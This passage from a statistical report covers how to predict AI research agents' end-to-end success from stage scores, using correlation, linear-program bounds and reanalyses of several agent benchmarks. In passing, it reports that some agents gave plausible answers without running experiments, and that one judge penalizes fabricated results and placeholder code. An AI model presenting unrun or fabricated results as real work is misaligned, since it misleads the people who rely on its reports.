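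Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, so a long context alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the effect is less likely to matter for today's reasoning agents. The task was also adding numbers, which is much simpler than research.

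Without planted errors, the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made errors on 8.9% of reasoning steps that followed an error and 3.1% of those that followed a correct step. It attributes the difference to propagation, but mixing hard and easy problems would produce the same pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about most of the evidence that errors lead to more errors, and counts the planted-error experiment among the few results that support a causal claim.

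Serval planted a different kind of error, a running count that was ten too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run. This is the simplest form of propagation, since the later counts were wrong only because the model continued from a wrong one. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that old errors made new ones more likely.

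### Restarting from a short record

If old errors or lost information in a long context cause later failures, restarting the agent without that context should reduce them. The tester stops the agent at a fixed point, such as when its code first runs, and restarts it with the original task and a short record of finished jobs, known faults, file locations and remaining work. Someone checks this record against the files. The comparison runs also restart, but keep their full history.

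Execution, conclusion and any later changes to the code should improve, and the correlation between execution and conclusion should fall. The original design was finished before the restart, so its score should be the same in both groups. If it differs by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the comparison.

Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy, but a model in their task needed only the latest total from its earlier work, and a research agent needs much more. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes a case in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed and the agents kept only a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs reached the time limit. A bad record could therefore make a restart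 look useless even if the long context was the problem.

An inaccurate record is also harmful. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether an agent's database update had taken effect and whether its history showed that the update had succeeded. When the update hadn't taken effect, a false record of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had, a true record of success raised the share from 38% to 49%. A research agent with a false record might skip an experiment that never ran or repeat one that did. The record also shouldn't contain new information about the goal or the cause of a bug, because the tester then couldn't tell whether the restart or the extra information helped.

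### Changing the model

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested another possible shared cause, the model itself, by changing the second agent's model in the 18,000 two-agent handoffs described earlier. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from another company did not weaken it significantly further.

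Because a handoff can spread errors, the researchers also tested arrangements in which agents received the task separately and never saw each other's work. Failures still coincided, and the link was again strongest between copies of the same model. Errors spreading between agents can't explain this, although tasks that are hard for every model might explain part of it. In one arrangement, two of the three agents always ran the same model while the third agent's model changed. The link between the two unchanged agents did not differ significantly in any of 15 comparisons, so drift in the tasks or servers is unlikely to explain the main result.

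Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that changing the model also changes how capable the agent is. This matters less for the model from another company, which failed about as often as the model it replaced. With that replacement, the two agents' failures were still strongly linked, so sharing a model explains only part of the dependence. The rest could come from propagation, hard tasks or weaknesses that both models have.

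The study is a preprint by independent researchers, and its tasks were in retail and finance rather than research. A tester could try the same change in a research run by having one model do the design and another write the code. But switching models would change the agent's understanding, debugging and use of context at once, so a weaker correlation would show that the model matters but not which weakness was responsible for the correlation.

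## Predicting end-to-end success from incomplete stage data

A tester who has a verdict for every stage of every run can find the end-to-end success rate by counting the runs that passed every stage. If some verdicts are missing, the tester has to infer the rate, and the right method depends on which stages they scored in the same runs. The order below largely follows Bhardwaj and colleagues.

| Available data | What to report |
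|---|---|
| Verdicts for every stage of the same full runs | The observed end-to-end rate, with an exact binomial interval |
| Verdicts for some pairs or triples of stages in the same runs | The lowest and highest end-to-end rates that fit the data |
| A separate in-pipeline rate for each stage | The limits from stage rates alone, usually too wide to use |
| Isolated rates only | A scenario, with its assumptions stated |

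### Counting full runs

In the earlier set of 200 invented runs, the agent passed all four stages in 58, an end-to-end rate of 0.29. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is 0.23 to 0.36. It uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation, which matters most when successes are rare. If none of 100 runs succeeds, the exact interval is 0 to 0.036, while the usual normal formula gives an interval of zero width.

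The exact interval assumes independent runs, but these 200 were five attempts at each of 40 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average pass rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

where ρ is the agent's true chance of success on a task and τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks. Suppose ρ has a standard deviation of 0.30 in the invented data. The standard error is then 0.053 for the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind, and even unlimited repeats of the same 40 tasks would only reduce it to 0.047. For the success rate on these 40 tasks alone, it is 0.024. Treating the runs as 200 independent trials gives 0.032, which is wrong for both questions. It would be right for 200 different tasks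 with one run each.

The tester must also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the rate looks good makes the interval misleading. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test that allows checking after every run. To test whether the end-to-end rate is above 0.50, for example, the tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, and concludes that the rate is above 0.50 if the score ever reaches 20, as it would if the first eight runs all succeeded. If each run's chance of success is at most 0.50, whatever happened in earlier runs, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

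Passing every stage is also different from getting the right final result. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a set of computational imaging tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded end to end in 8 of the 22 cases where its plan was sound but its functions failed their own tests. Error messages and poor images in the full run helped it correct the code. In other cases, the plan and functions were sound but the agent failed to fit the parts together. The limits below apply only to passing every stage.

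### Finding the limits with a linear program

Suppose a tester has scored only two of the three stages in each run: design and implementation in some runs, implementation and conclusion in others, and design and conclusion in the rest. George Boole studied problems of this kind in the nineteenth century, and Theodore Hailperin later wrote them as linear programs (*Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*, 2021). A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum, subject to conditions on other weighted sums.

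Take the three-part example from earlier, in which each stage passes in 60% of runs and each pair passes together in 46.5%.

1. List every pattern of passes and failures. Three stages have eight patterns, from PPP to FFF, and each gets an unknown probability.
2. Write each measurement as a sum of these unknowns. The joint pass rate for design and implementation gives PPP + PPF = 0.465, and the design rate gives PPP + PPF + PFP + PFF = 0.60. The eight probabilities add up to 1.
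3. Find the lowest and highest values of PPP that satisfy all the equations without making any probability negative.

Software normally does the last step, but this case is easy to solve by hand. Let t be the probability of PPP. The equations then determine everything else:

- Each pattern with exactly two passes has probability 0.465 − t.
- Each pattern with exactly one pass has probability t − 0.330.
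- FFF has probability 0.595 − t.

None of these can be negative, so t lies between 0.330 and 0.465. From the stage rates alone, t could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60. The product of the rates, 0.216, is outside the narrower range, so these stages can't be independent.

| Stages passed | Lowest end-to-end rate | One-factor Gaussian model | Highest end-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 39% | 47% |
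| 2 | 40% | 22% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 19% | 40% |
| 0 | 27% | 20% | 13% |

All three columns have the same stage and pair rates. The limits are sharp, meaning that an agent with these rates could be at either extreme, so narrowing them requires more data. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, uses dynamic programming to derive sharp limits of this kind and shows that the method is equivalent to Hailperin's program.

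Pair rates are less informative for longer tasks. For four stages that each pass 70% of the time, with a phi of 0.26 between every pair, the limits on end-to-end success are 0.23 and 0.49. For ten such stages, they are 0 and 0.43. The calculation also grows quickly, because each extra stage doubles the number of pass/fail patterns. Ten stages have 1,024 patterns, and fifty have about a quadrillion. Researchers often group patterns to make the program smaller, which usually widens the limits, according to *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020).

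### Allowing for measurement error

Measured rates are estimates, and if the tester measured the pairs in different runs, chance differences can make the equations impossible to satisfy together. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore give each rate an exact binomial interval and let the program use any values inside the intervals. They divide a 5% risk of error among all the intervals, so the lowest end-to-end rate the program finds is a lower bound at 95% confidence. This bound requires independent runs but holds however the stages depend on one another.

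In a test of this, four agents running the same model each attempted 717 retail and finance tasks. The arithmetic is the same for research stages, which the test did not include. All four agents passed the same 382 tasks, a rate of 0.5328.

| Rates supplied to the program | Limits if the measured rates were exact | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four single rates and six pairs | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
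| The same, plus four triples | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

Triples help so much because they leave only one quantity free to vary. Four stages have 16 possible combinations of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. The single and pair rates, with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, give 11 equations, and the triples bring the total to 15.

The guaranteed minimum is still far below the observed rate because it allows for the worst combination of errors in all 14 estimates. Counting the 382 joint passes directly would give a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 0.50. Testers should score every stage in the same runs when they can.

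Adding a measurement can, in principle, lower the guaranteed minimum, because dividing the risk of error among more intervals makes each one wider. Reserving a share for all 14 rates from the start prevents this, though it lowers the minimum from pairs alone to 0.2357. (One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that develops the software, but the proofs don't depend on its performance.)

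### When only separate stage rates exist

When four stages each succeed 70% of the time within the pipeline, the earlier limits of 0 and 0.70 on end-to-end success are too wide to guide most decisions. Success rates measured by testing each stage separately don't guarantee even that range. In the neuroscience pipeline that Horstmann and colleagues studied, agents running Opus 4.6 solved the statistical comparison as a separate task but never passed it in a full run.

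Multiplying success rates from separate tests can also underestimate end-to-end success. The milestone method, which AI developers have used to test for dangerous abilities, starts an agent from a prepared state at each step of a task and combines the success rates. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found that the method's estimates varied less than those from running whole tasks, but were too low for many realistic tasks.

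The guarantee from Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier would make the product of the stage success rates a lower limit on end-to-end success, but only if each rate holds from every correct state the agent can reach. An average over prepared inputs doesn't establish this, because the agent may reach harder states on its own.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying average pass rates can also underestimate end-to-end success. If a hidden condition makes the agent pass both of two steps in half of its runs and neither in the rest, testing each step separately gives two pass rates of 0.5 and a product of 0.25, but the agent completes the task half the time.

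The bound on end-to-end success also depends on how the agent retries. Their paper considers an agent that fails all ten tests at each of four steps. These results can show with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%, but only up to a certain number of attempts at individual steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the bound holds for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the bound holds for only 10, because the agent no longer needs an unbroken series of successes. Research agents usually keep their files after a failure, so they are closer to the second case. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success is never higher in a real run than in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

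### Fitted models and false confidence

A forecaster who needs a single number can fit a model of the dependence. The one-factor Gaussian model gives each run a hidden quality Z and each stage its own random disturbance ε, all drawn from standard normal distributions. In the three-stage example, a stage passes if

$$0.8Z + 0.6\varepsilon > -0.253$$

This reproduces the stage rates of 0.60 and the pair rates of 0.465 and predicts an end-to-end rate of 0.392. The true rate for the agent in the "lowest" column of the earlier table is 0.330, and no amount of stage and pair data would reveal the error.

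More data makes the problem worse, because the forecaster's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs while the model's error stays at 0.062. Eventually the whole confidence interval lies above the true rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with simulated data from both agents. They drew 200 datasets of each size, calculated a 95% lower confidence limit from the model fitted to each, and counted how often the limit was at or below the true rate.

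| Runs per dataset | Gaussian model is correct | Gaussian model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The guaranteed minimum from the linear program was correct in all 1,600 datasets. The right-hand column uses the lowest end-to-end rate consistent with the pair data, so it shows that a fitted model can fail badly, but not how often real agents would cause such a failure.

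Fitted models can still help choose a plausible value between the limits. For the three-stage example, the earlier shared-cause model gives 0.36 and the varying-quality model gives 0.39. A forecaster could report 0.36 to 0.39 as the likely range and 0.33 to 0.47 as the possible range. A wide gap between a model's estimate and the guaranteed minimum also suggests that measuring triples would help.

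A small sample of full runs can test the Gaussian model. It predicts that about nine of 50 runs will pass exactly one of the three stages, while the agent with the lowest end-to-end rate would have no such runs.

### Forecasts for better models

Suppose a forecaster expects the next agent to pass each of four stages 90% of the time, up from 70% for today's agent. This forecast implies an end-to-end success rate of about 66% if the remaining failures are independent, and 90% if they all come from one shared cause.

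The current agent's correlation doesn't settle which forecast is better. In the shared-cause model with c = 0.1, a misunderstanding ruins a tenth of today's runs, phi is 0.26 and the end-to-end rate is 0.33. The agent could reach stage rates of 0.90 in several ways:

| What happens as stage rates rise to 0.90 | Runs ruined by a misunderstanding | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstandings disappear | 0% | 0.66 |
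| The odds ratio stays at 3.25 | 1.6% | 0.69 |
| Phi stays at 0.26 | 2.8% | 0.71 |
| Misunderstandings still cause a third of each stage's failures | 3.3% | 0.73 |
| Misunderstandings are as common as before and all other failures disappear | 10% | 0.90 |

The three middle rows each keep the dependence "the same" in a different sense, so they give different forecasts. Carrying forward today's dependence factor is also unreliable. Today's end-to-end rate is 1.37 times the product of the stage rates, and multiplying 0.66 by 1.37 gives 0.90, the highest rate possible. If today's correlation were stronger, this method would predict an impossible rate.

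Which row is most realistic depends on whether progress removes shared weaknesses faster than isolated mistakes. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes that errors common to many models disappear more slowly than errors peculiar to one. Two other papers give this some support. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after adjusting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. But both papers compare different models on the same questions, and one agent's design and code could fail in separate runs even if every other model made the same mistakes.

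*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found what looks like the opposite trend. On synthetic tasks, larger models had much less bias (errors that recur in every attempt), but variance (errors that change between attempts) fell by less. An occasional misreading of the question counts as variance but can still ruin every stage of the run in which it occurs, so this result doesn't imply that future models' failures will be more scattered across research stages.

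Dependence can also change abruptly with the type of model, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' planted-error experiment when the models reasoned before answering.

Improving one stage can also raise the success rate of the next. In the supplementary handoff test, the second agent ran the Mistral model throughout. It failed on 37% of tasks when the first agent ran the same model, but on only 6% when the first agent ran a Grok model, probably because it received better work. A forecaster who raised only the first agent's success rate would have missed most of the improvement. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents they tested.

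Until the new model is available, a reasonable forecast of end-to-end success for stage rates of 0.90 is a range from about 0.66 to 0.90, along with a statement of which failures are expected to remain. Negative dependence could lower the rate to 0.60, for example if the stages compete for time. Once the model is available, 50 full runs on different tasks would usually be enough to distinguish 0.66 from 0.90, but distinguishing 0.66 from 0.73 would take about 350 runs.

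## What published results show about the product rule

None of the studies below has the data to measure both the dependence factor and the setting factor, and some of their numbers support a different conclusion from the one their authors drew.

### Stage scores from full research runs

EXP-Bench comes closest to a direct test of dependence between stages, because its stage scores come from full runs. For each agent, Kon and colleagues report an average implementation score, the share of runs whose code executed, and the share whose code both suited the task and executed. If implementation and execution were independent, the third figure would be the product of the first two. The agents use the OpenHands and IterativeAgent harnesses, and the run counts below follow from the published percentages.

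| Model and harness | Runs checked | Implementation | Execution | Both, if independent | Both, observed | Runs expected | Runs observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 235 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 11.6% | 14.9% | 27 | 35 |
| o3-mini, OpenHands | 420 | 20.3% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenHands | 237 | 26.2% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 6 | 3 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, OpenHands | 56 | 19.5% | 26.8% | 5.2% | 0% | 3 | 0 |
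| DeepSeek R1, OpenHands | 140 | 10.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, IterativeAgent | 111 | 20.6% | 25.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 6 | 6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, IterativeAgent | 215 | 10.0% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 0% | 4 | 0 |

If the stages were independent, we would expect 59 joint passes across all seven agents, and there were 56. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest excess over its expected number. Its code executed in 78 runs and suited the task in 35 of those (45%), compared with an average implementation score of 35%. An excess at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and this is the most favourable of seven comparisons.

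Partial credit is one reason the close overall agreement is weaker evidence for independence than it appears. The joint score seems to be pass-or-fail, since every published percentage matches a whole number of runs, but the implementation score is the average share of required components that the agent included. With IterativeAgent, Nova Pro averaged 10% on implementation, but none of its 39 working programs suited the task. If each program had a tenth of the required components, none would pass implementation, and independence would predict no joint passes instead of four. Partial credit therefore makes the prediction too high, which can hide positive dependence.

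The difference in task subsets probably has the opposite effect. The implementation average covers all 461 tasks, but the execution rate covers only the checked runs, which exclude runs that broke the rules and so may well exclude worse code. If Sonnet's implementation score averaged 45% on the 235 checked tasks and 25% on the rest, its overall average would still be 35%, and the excess in the table would disappear.

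Other findings give reason to expect little dependence between these two stages. The most common execution failures were environment and dependency errors, such as a missing software library, which may have little to do with whether the method is right. Kon and colleagues found that OpenHands agents often gave plausible answers without running the experiment. Such answers can earn credit for design and implementation but not for execution.

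Complete successes in EXP-Bench are too rare to show whether the product rule holds. Multiplying all four average scores predicts an all-stage pass rate of 0.12% for o3-mini and 0.25% for Sonnet, or about one run between them, but they had three. Across all the agents, only five or six checked runs (about 0.4%) had the design, implementation and conclusion right. Three of those, roughly half, also had code that executed, compared with 17% of all checked runs. This suggests positive dependence, but the sample is very small. EXP-Bench also has no isolated tests, so it can't provide a setting factor, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

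AstaBench has the same limitation. The Allen Institute for AI's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that the best agent in the original tests often completed 60% to 70% of the steps in the harder set of end-to-end tasks but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. The ten-step calculation by Bragg and colleagues described earlier predicts 2.8% at a step rate of 70%, and the same calculation gives 0.6% at 60%. The observed 3% is one task in 40, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.06% to 13%, so the dependence factor could be far below 1 or as high as about 20. The prediction also depends heavily on the number of steps. At a step rate of 70%, it would be 5.8% for eight steps and 1.4% for twelve.

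Ai2 published higher AstaBench scores in April 2026, but they don't provide a better test of the product rule. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0% across all categories, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 54.5%. In the end-to-end category, Opus 4.7 scored 10.2 points more than Opus 4.6, a 17% improvement, which implies scores of about 70% and 60%. Under the product rule, that gain would make perfect completion nearly five times as common. If all the steps passed or failed together, perfect completion would rise only from 60% to 70%. Ai2's announcement doesn't include the new share of perfectly completed tasks, so we can't tell which prediction is closer. Ai2 also switched to a stricter judge that penalizes fabricated results and placeholder code more reliably, and rescored the earlier agents.

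One comparison in the update counts against forecasting from separate tests. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.7 in literature understanding, coding and data analysis, so multiplying those scores would predict that it also does better on complete research projects, but Opus 4.7 did better on the end-to-end tasks. This could mean that GPT-5.5 loses more of its ability in full runs. However, the component categories use different tasks from the end-to-end category, and the end-to-end judge is, like Opus 4.7, a Claude model.

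### Research stages tested alone and in full runs

Horstmann and colleagues tested agents on the same research stages separately and as one full task. The agents analysed recordings of fruit flies to find out whether activating particular neurons with light changed how the flies walked. The analysis has seven stages, including tracking each fly, locating 21 points on its body, classifying when it walks and comparing groups statistically. In one version of the full task, the agent received all the instructions from the separate stage tests, so missing information can't explain a worse result.

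The table shows average scores over three attempts, on a scale where 1 is the pass mark.

| Stage | Model | Score alone | Score in full run | Full runs that passed the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating body points | Opus 4.6 | 1.38 | 0.70 | 1 of 3 |
| Locating body points | GPT-5.4 | 1.36 | 0.25 | 0 of 3 |
| Classifying walking | Opus 4.6 | 2.28 | 1.14 | 2 of 3 |
| Classifying walking | GPT-5.4 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1 of 3 |
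| Statistical comparison | Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0 of 3 |
| Statistical comparison | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0 of 3 |

Horstmann and colleagues graded the body-point and walking stages on separate test data, so an earlier mistake in the run could not spoil the input. The lower scores therefore show that agents did worse work on these stages inside a full run. This is the clearest published evidence that the setting factor can be well below 1 even when errors do not propagate.

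Some of the loss came from carelessness. In the six full runs with complete instructions, nearly half of the submitted body-point and walking models broke the required file interface, so the graders could not evaluate them. The agents also chose simpler methods: Opus 4.6 trained its body-point networks for less time, and GPT-5.4 left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which it had always used when working on that stage alone. Format errors would also create positive dependence if an agent tended to make them in the same run, but the published averages don't show whether this happened.

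The statistical comparison used results from earlier stages, so errors in those results could have caused its failures. To check, the researchers took the analysis code from the full runs and gave it correct inputs. With only the fly tracking corrected, all six runs still failed. With correct inputs from every earlier stage, the code passed in two of three runs for Opus 4.6 and one of three for GPT-5.4. Much of the failure at this stage therefore came from earlier errors. For Opus 4.6, some of it also seems to have come from weaker code than the model wrote when the comparison was its only task.

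The product rule's prediction for the whole pipeline was still correct, but only because no agent passed fly tracking even as a separate task. That made the product of the isolated pass rates zero, and no full run succeeded. With no successful runs, the data provide no estimate of the dependence factor. The individual rates are also very uncertain, since an agent that passes a stage in all three attempts could have a true pass rate as low as 29%. The drop in pass rates at several stages is more convincing than any single comparison, but the study covers only one pipeline in one field.

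### Chains of twenty subtasks

APIFlow-Bench, from the software company Postman, has the largest published gap above the product. Its agents call web services (for example, to renew an expired password and then fetch a reading), so its tasks are not research. Wan and colleagues first measured how often each model completed individual subtasks, then gave it chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same simulated environment. They calculated the product separately for each model and environment, so mixing strong and weak models can't account for the gap.

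For chains of two subtasks, the completion rate predicted by the product rule was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4%, but agents completed 74.4% of the chains. These figures come from nine environments and exclude two others in which no model completed a 20-subtask chain.

The observed rate is 1.8 times the product of the isolated rates. This ratio combines the dependence and setting factors, and separating them would require in-pipeline rates. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio also includes the grading effect mentioned earlier, since the grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on.

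A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A 41.4% chance of passing 20 independent subtasks corresponds to about 95.7% for each, and

$$0.957^{6.7} \approx 0.744$$

The product rule would match the result even if failures were independent, provided that completing a chain required success at only about seven subtasks of average difficulty. This seems plausible because successful runs on these chains made a median of only 14 calls, and an agent could hardly have completed 20 separate subtasks with so few.

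The failures were also concentrated in two environments, which account for 169 of the 219. Agents passed 4.2% of the 95 runs in one and 17.9% of the 95 in the other. In 167 of the 169 failures, the agent reached the correct final state but then submitted an unacceptable answer, for example one with a wrong value or a missing field.

In the other seven environments, agents completed about 92.5% of the 20-subtask chains, almost the same as their 92.9% success rate on single subtasks across the benchmark. So in most environments a chain of 20 was hardly more difficult than one subtask, and in two it was nearly impossible. The 74.4% average describes neither group and depends heavily on which environments were selected. If one of the seven had resembled the two difficult ones, the average would have been about nine points lower.

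Wan and colleagues suggest that competence within a run is also correlated, because a model that handles the early subtasks in an environment tends to handle the later ones. This is plausible, but can't be quantified from their comparison. Anyone could measure it by scoring every subtask in the chains from the 44,362 public transcripts. Until someone does, the result is good evidence that multiplying subtask scores underestimates success on this benchmark, but poor evidence that correlation is the cause.

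### Can correlation push success below the product?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Beyond pass@1* and also attribute it to positive correlation. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from five minutes or less to two hours or more. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses.

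Khanal and colleagues predicted a model's success rate on longer tasks by treating each one as several short tasks in a row and raising the model's short-task success rate to the matching power. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted rate on long tasks was 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but it completed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks, so its predicted rate on medium tasks was 0.535², or 28.6%, but it completed only 12.1%. Khanal and colleagues argue that an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to persist in it, so errors are positively correlated and success falls faster than the product.

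For two steps with fixed pass rates, the covariance identity rules this out, because positive covariance raises the chance of passing both. The paper's appendix claims otherwise. It assumes that each of T steps fails with probability ε and that failures at any two steps have covariance ρε², then gives this upper limit:

$$P(\text{all pass}) \le \exp\left(-\varepsilon T - \frac{\rho\varepsilon^2 T(T-1)}{2}\right)$$

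Take two steps that each fail 30% of the time and always pass or fail together. Their covariance is 0.21, and both pass in 70% of runs. The formula says that both can pass in at most

$$e^{-0.60-0.21} = 0.44$$

The derivation wrongly assumes that more variation in the number of errors leaves fewer runs without any. If the average number of errors stays the same, a wider spread can mean more runs with many errors and more runs with none. When there are only two steps, a wider spread always increases both.

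With three or more steps, the end-to-end rate can be below the product even when every pair of steps is positively correlated, as an earlier example showed. Persistence in error can't cause this shortfall, because it lowers the in-pipeline product without changing the end-to-end rate. If one mistake already prevents full success, further mistakes by the agent only lower the pass rates at later steps.

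The paper's own results don't show a general shortfall either. The table shows the average of the predictions from the same method for all ten models. The power of 8 for very long tasks continues the pattern.

| Task length | Power | Average prediction | Average observed | Models above their prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 5 to 30 minutes | 2 | 62.1% | 59.8% | 4 of 10 |
| Long, 30 to 120 minutes | 4 | 45.6% | 50.5% | 8 of 10 |
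| Very long, 120 minutes or more | 8 | 29.0% | 52.1% | 10 of 10 |

Most models fell below the formula's prediction on medium tasks, but only two did on long tasks. Even Mistral Nemo, which fell far short on medium tasks, completed 12.1% of long tasks, more than the predicted 8.2%.

These comparisons can't identify the dependence or the setting factor, because the longer tasks were not chains of the shorter ones. The time a task takes a person was also a poor guide to how much work an agent had to do. Some document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes required only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length required 15 to 25. Average partial scores for software fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but those for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The exponents are therefore guesses, and a wrong exponent can make the prediction too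 high or too low.

Khanal and colleagues also cite early failures as a "direct fingerprint" of correlated errors. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. But when a run fails at its first subtask, there is no earlier failure for it to correlate with. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

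Their partial scores do contain evidence of positive dependence, and it points in the expected direction. Each task has three to six subtasks, and the partial score is the weighted share that the agent completed. On long tasks, Qwen3 32B had an average partial score of 0.59 and fully completed 46% of tasks. If it had passed equally weighted subtasks independently at a rate of 0.59, it would have completed

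$$0.59^3 = 0.21 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.59^6 = 0.04$$

of tasks with three or six subtasks. Different weights and unequal subtask rates would change these figures somewhat, but probably not enough to reach 0.46. Successes and failures therefore clustered, and more runs achieved full marks as a result. Some clustering follows from the design, because one subtask may be to fix a fault and the next to pass the tests that detect it. Some must come from differences between tasks. So the figures suggest a dependence factor well above 1 across the test set, without showing that anything varied between runs at the same task.

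### Constant and falling failure rates

Forecasters would not need stage scores if they had a formula for how success falls with task length. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, lists whether any general theory of this kind exists as an open problem. The simplest candidate is Toby Ord's 2025 half-life model.

Ord used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had estimated how long skilled people need for a range of tasks and recorded how often AI agents completed them. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results well. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person h hours, it completes this share of tasks that take t hours:

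$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

In Ord's model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failure at any one of them makes the whole task fail. This is the product rule applied to task length instead of the number of stages. But the data record only whether each task succeeded, not which parts passed, so a good fit can't show that the parts fail independently. Ord left open whether the pattern would hold for other sets of tasks.

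Hamilton later reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall with task length:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

A shape parameter k of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a value below 1 gives a falling one. Hamilton's analysis favoured a falling rate, and Ord has since moved towards that view. The next table compares k = 1 with an illustrative k of 0.6 for an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks.

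| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

With a falling rate, the agent is less reliable on short tasks but far more likely to complete long ones. The two forecasts agree exactly at one hour but differ by a factor of more than 20 at eight hours.

A mix of easy and hard tasks produces a falling failure rate even if the agent never changes, so a falling rate does not by itself show that an agent becomes more dependable once it has got through the start of a task. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy, and the agent gets through each hour of work on them with probability 0.90. The other half are hard, and the probability is 0.50. Within each kind of task, hours are independent and the failure rate is constant.

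| Hour of work | Chance of failing in this hour if no failure so far | Runs without a failure by the end | Share of those runs on easy tasks | Runs without a failure at a constant 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| 2 | 24% | 53% | 76% | 49% |
| 3 | 19% | 43% | 85% | 34% |
| 4 | 16% | 36% | 91% | 24% |
| 8 | 11% | 22% | 99% | 6% |

The failure rate falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail first. By the end of the fourth hour, nine in ten of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier varying-quality model, where each pass was further evidence of a good run. The failure rate would also fall if runs varied in quality on identical tasks, or if the agent became more reliable as it worked.

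Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. In the example, the agent completes 36% of four-hour tasks. If all those tasks were equally hard for it, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 13% of the time, even if the quality of individual runs varied. With the mix of easy and hard tasks, both succeed 22% of the time, because most successes are on the easy tasks.

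The explanation matters when forecasting a particular task. The falling curve predicts 36% success on a four-hour task chosen at random from this set. If the forecaster knows that the task is one of the hard ones, multiplication gives exactly the right prediction, which is 0.50⁴, or 6%.
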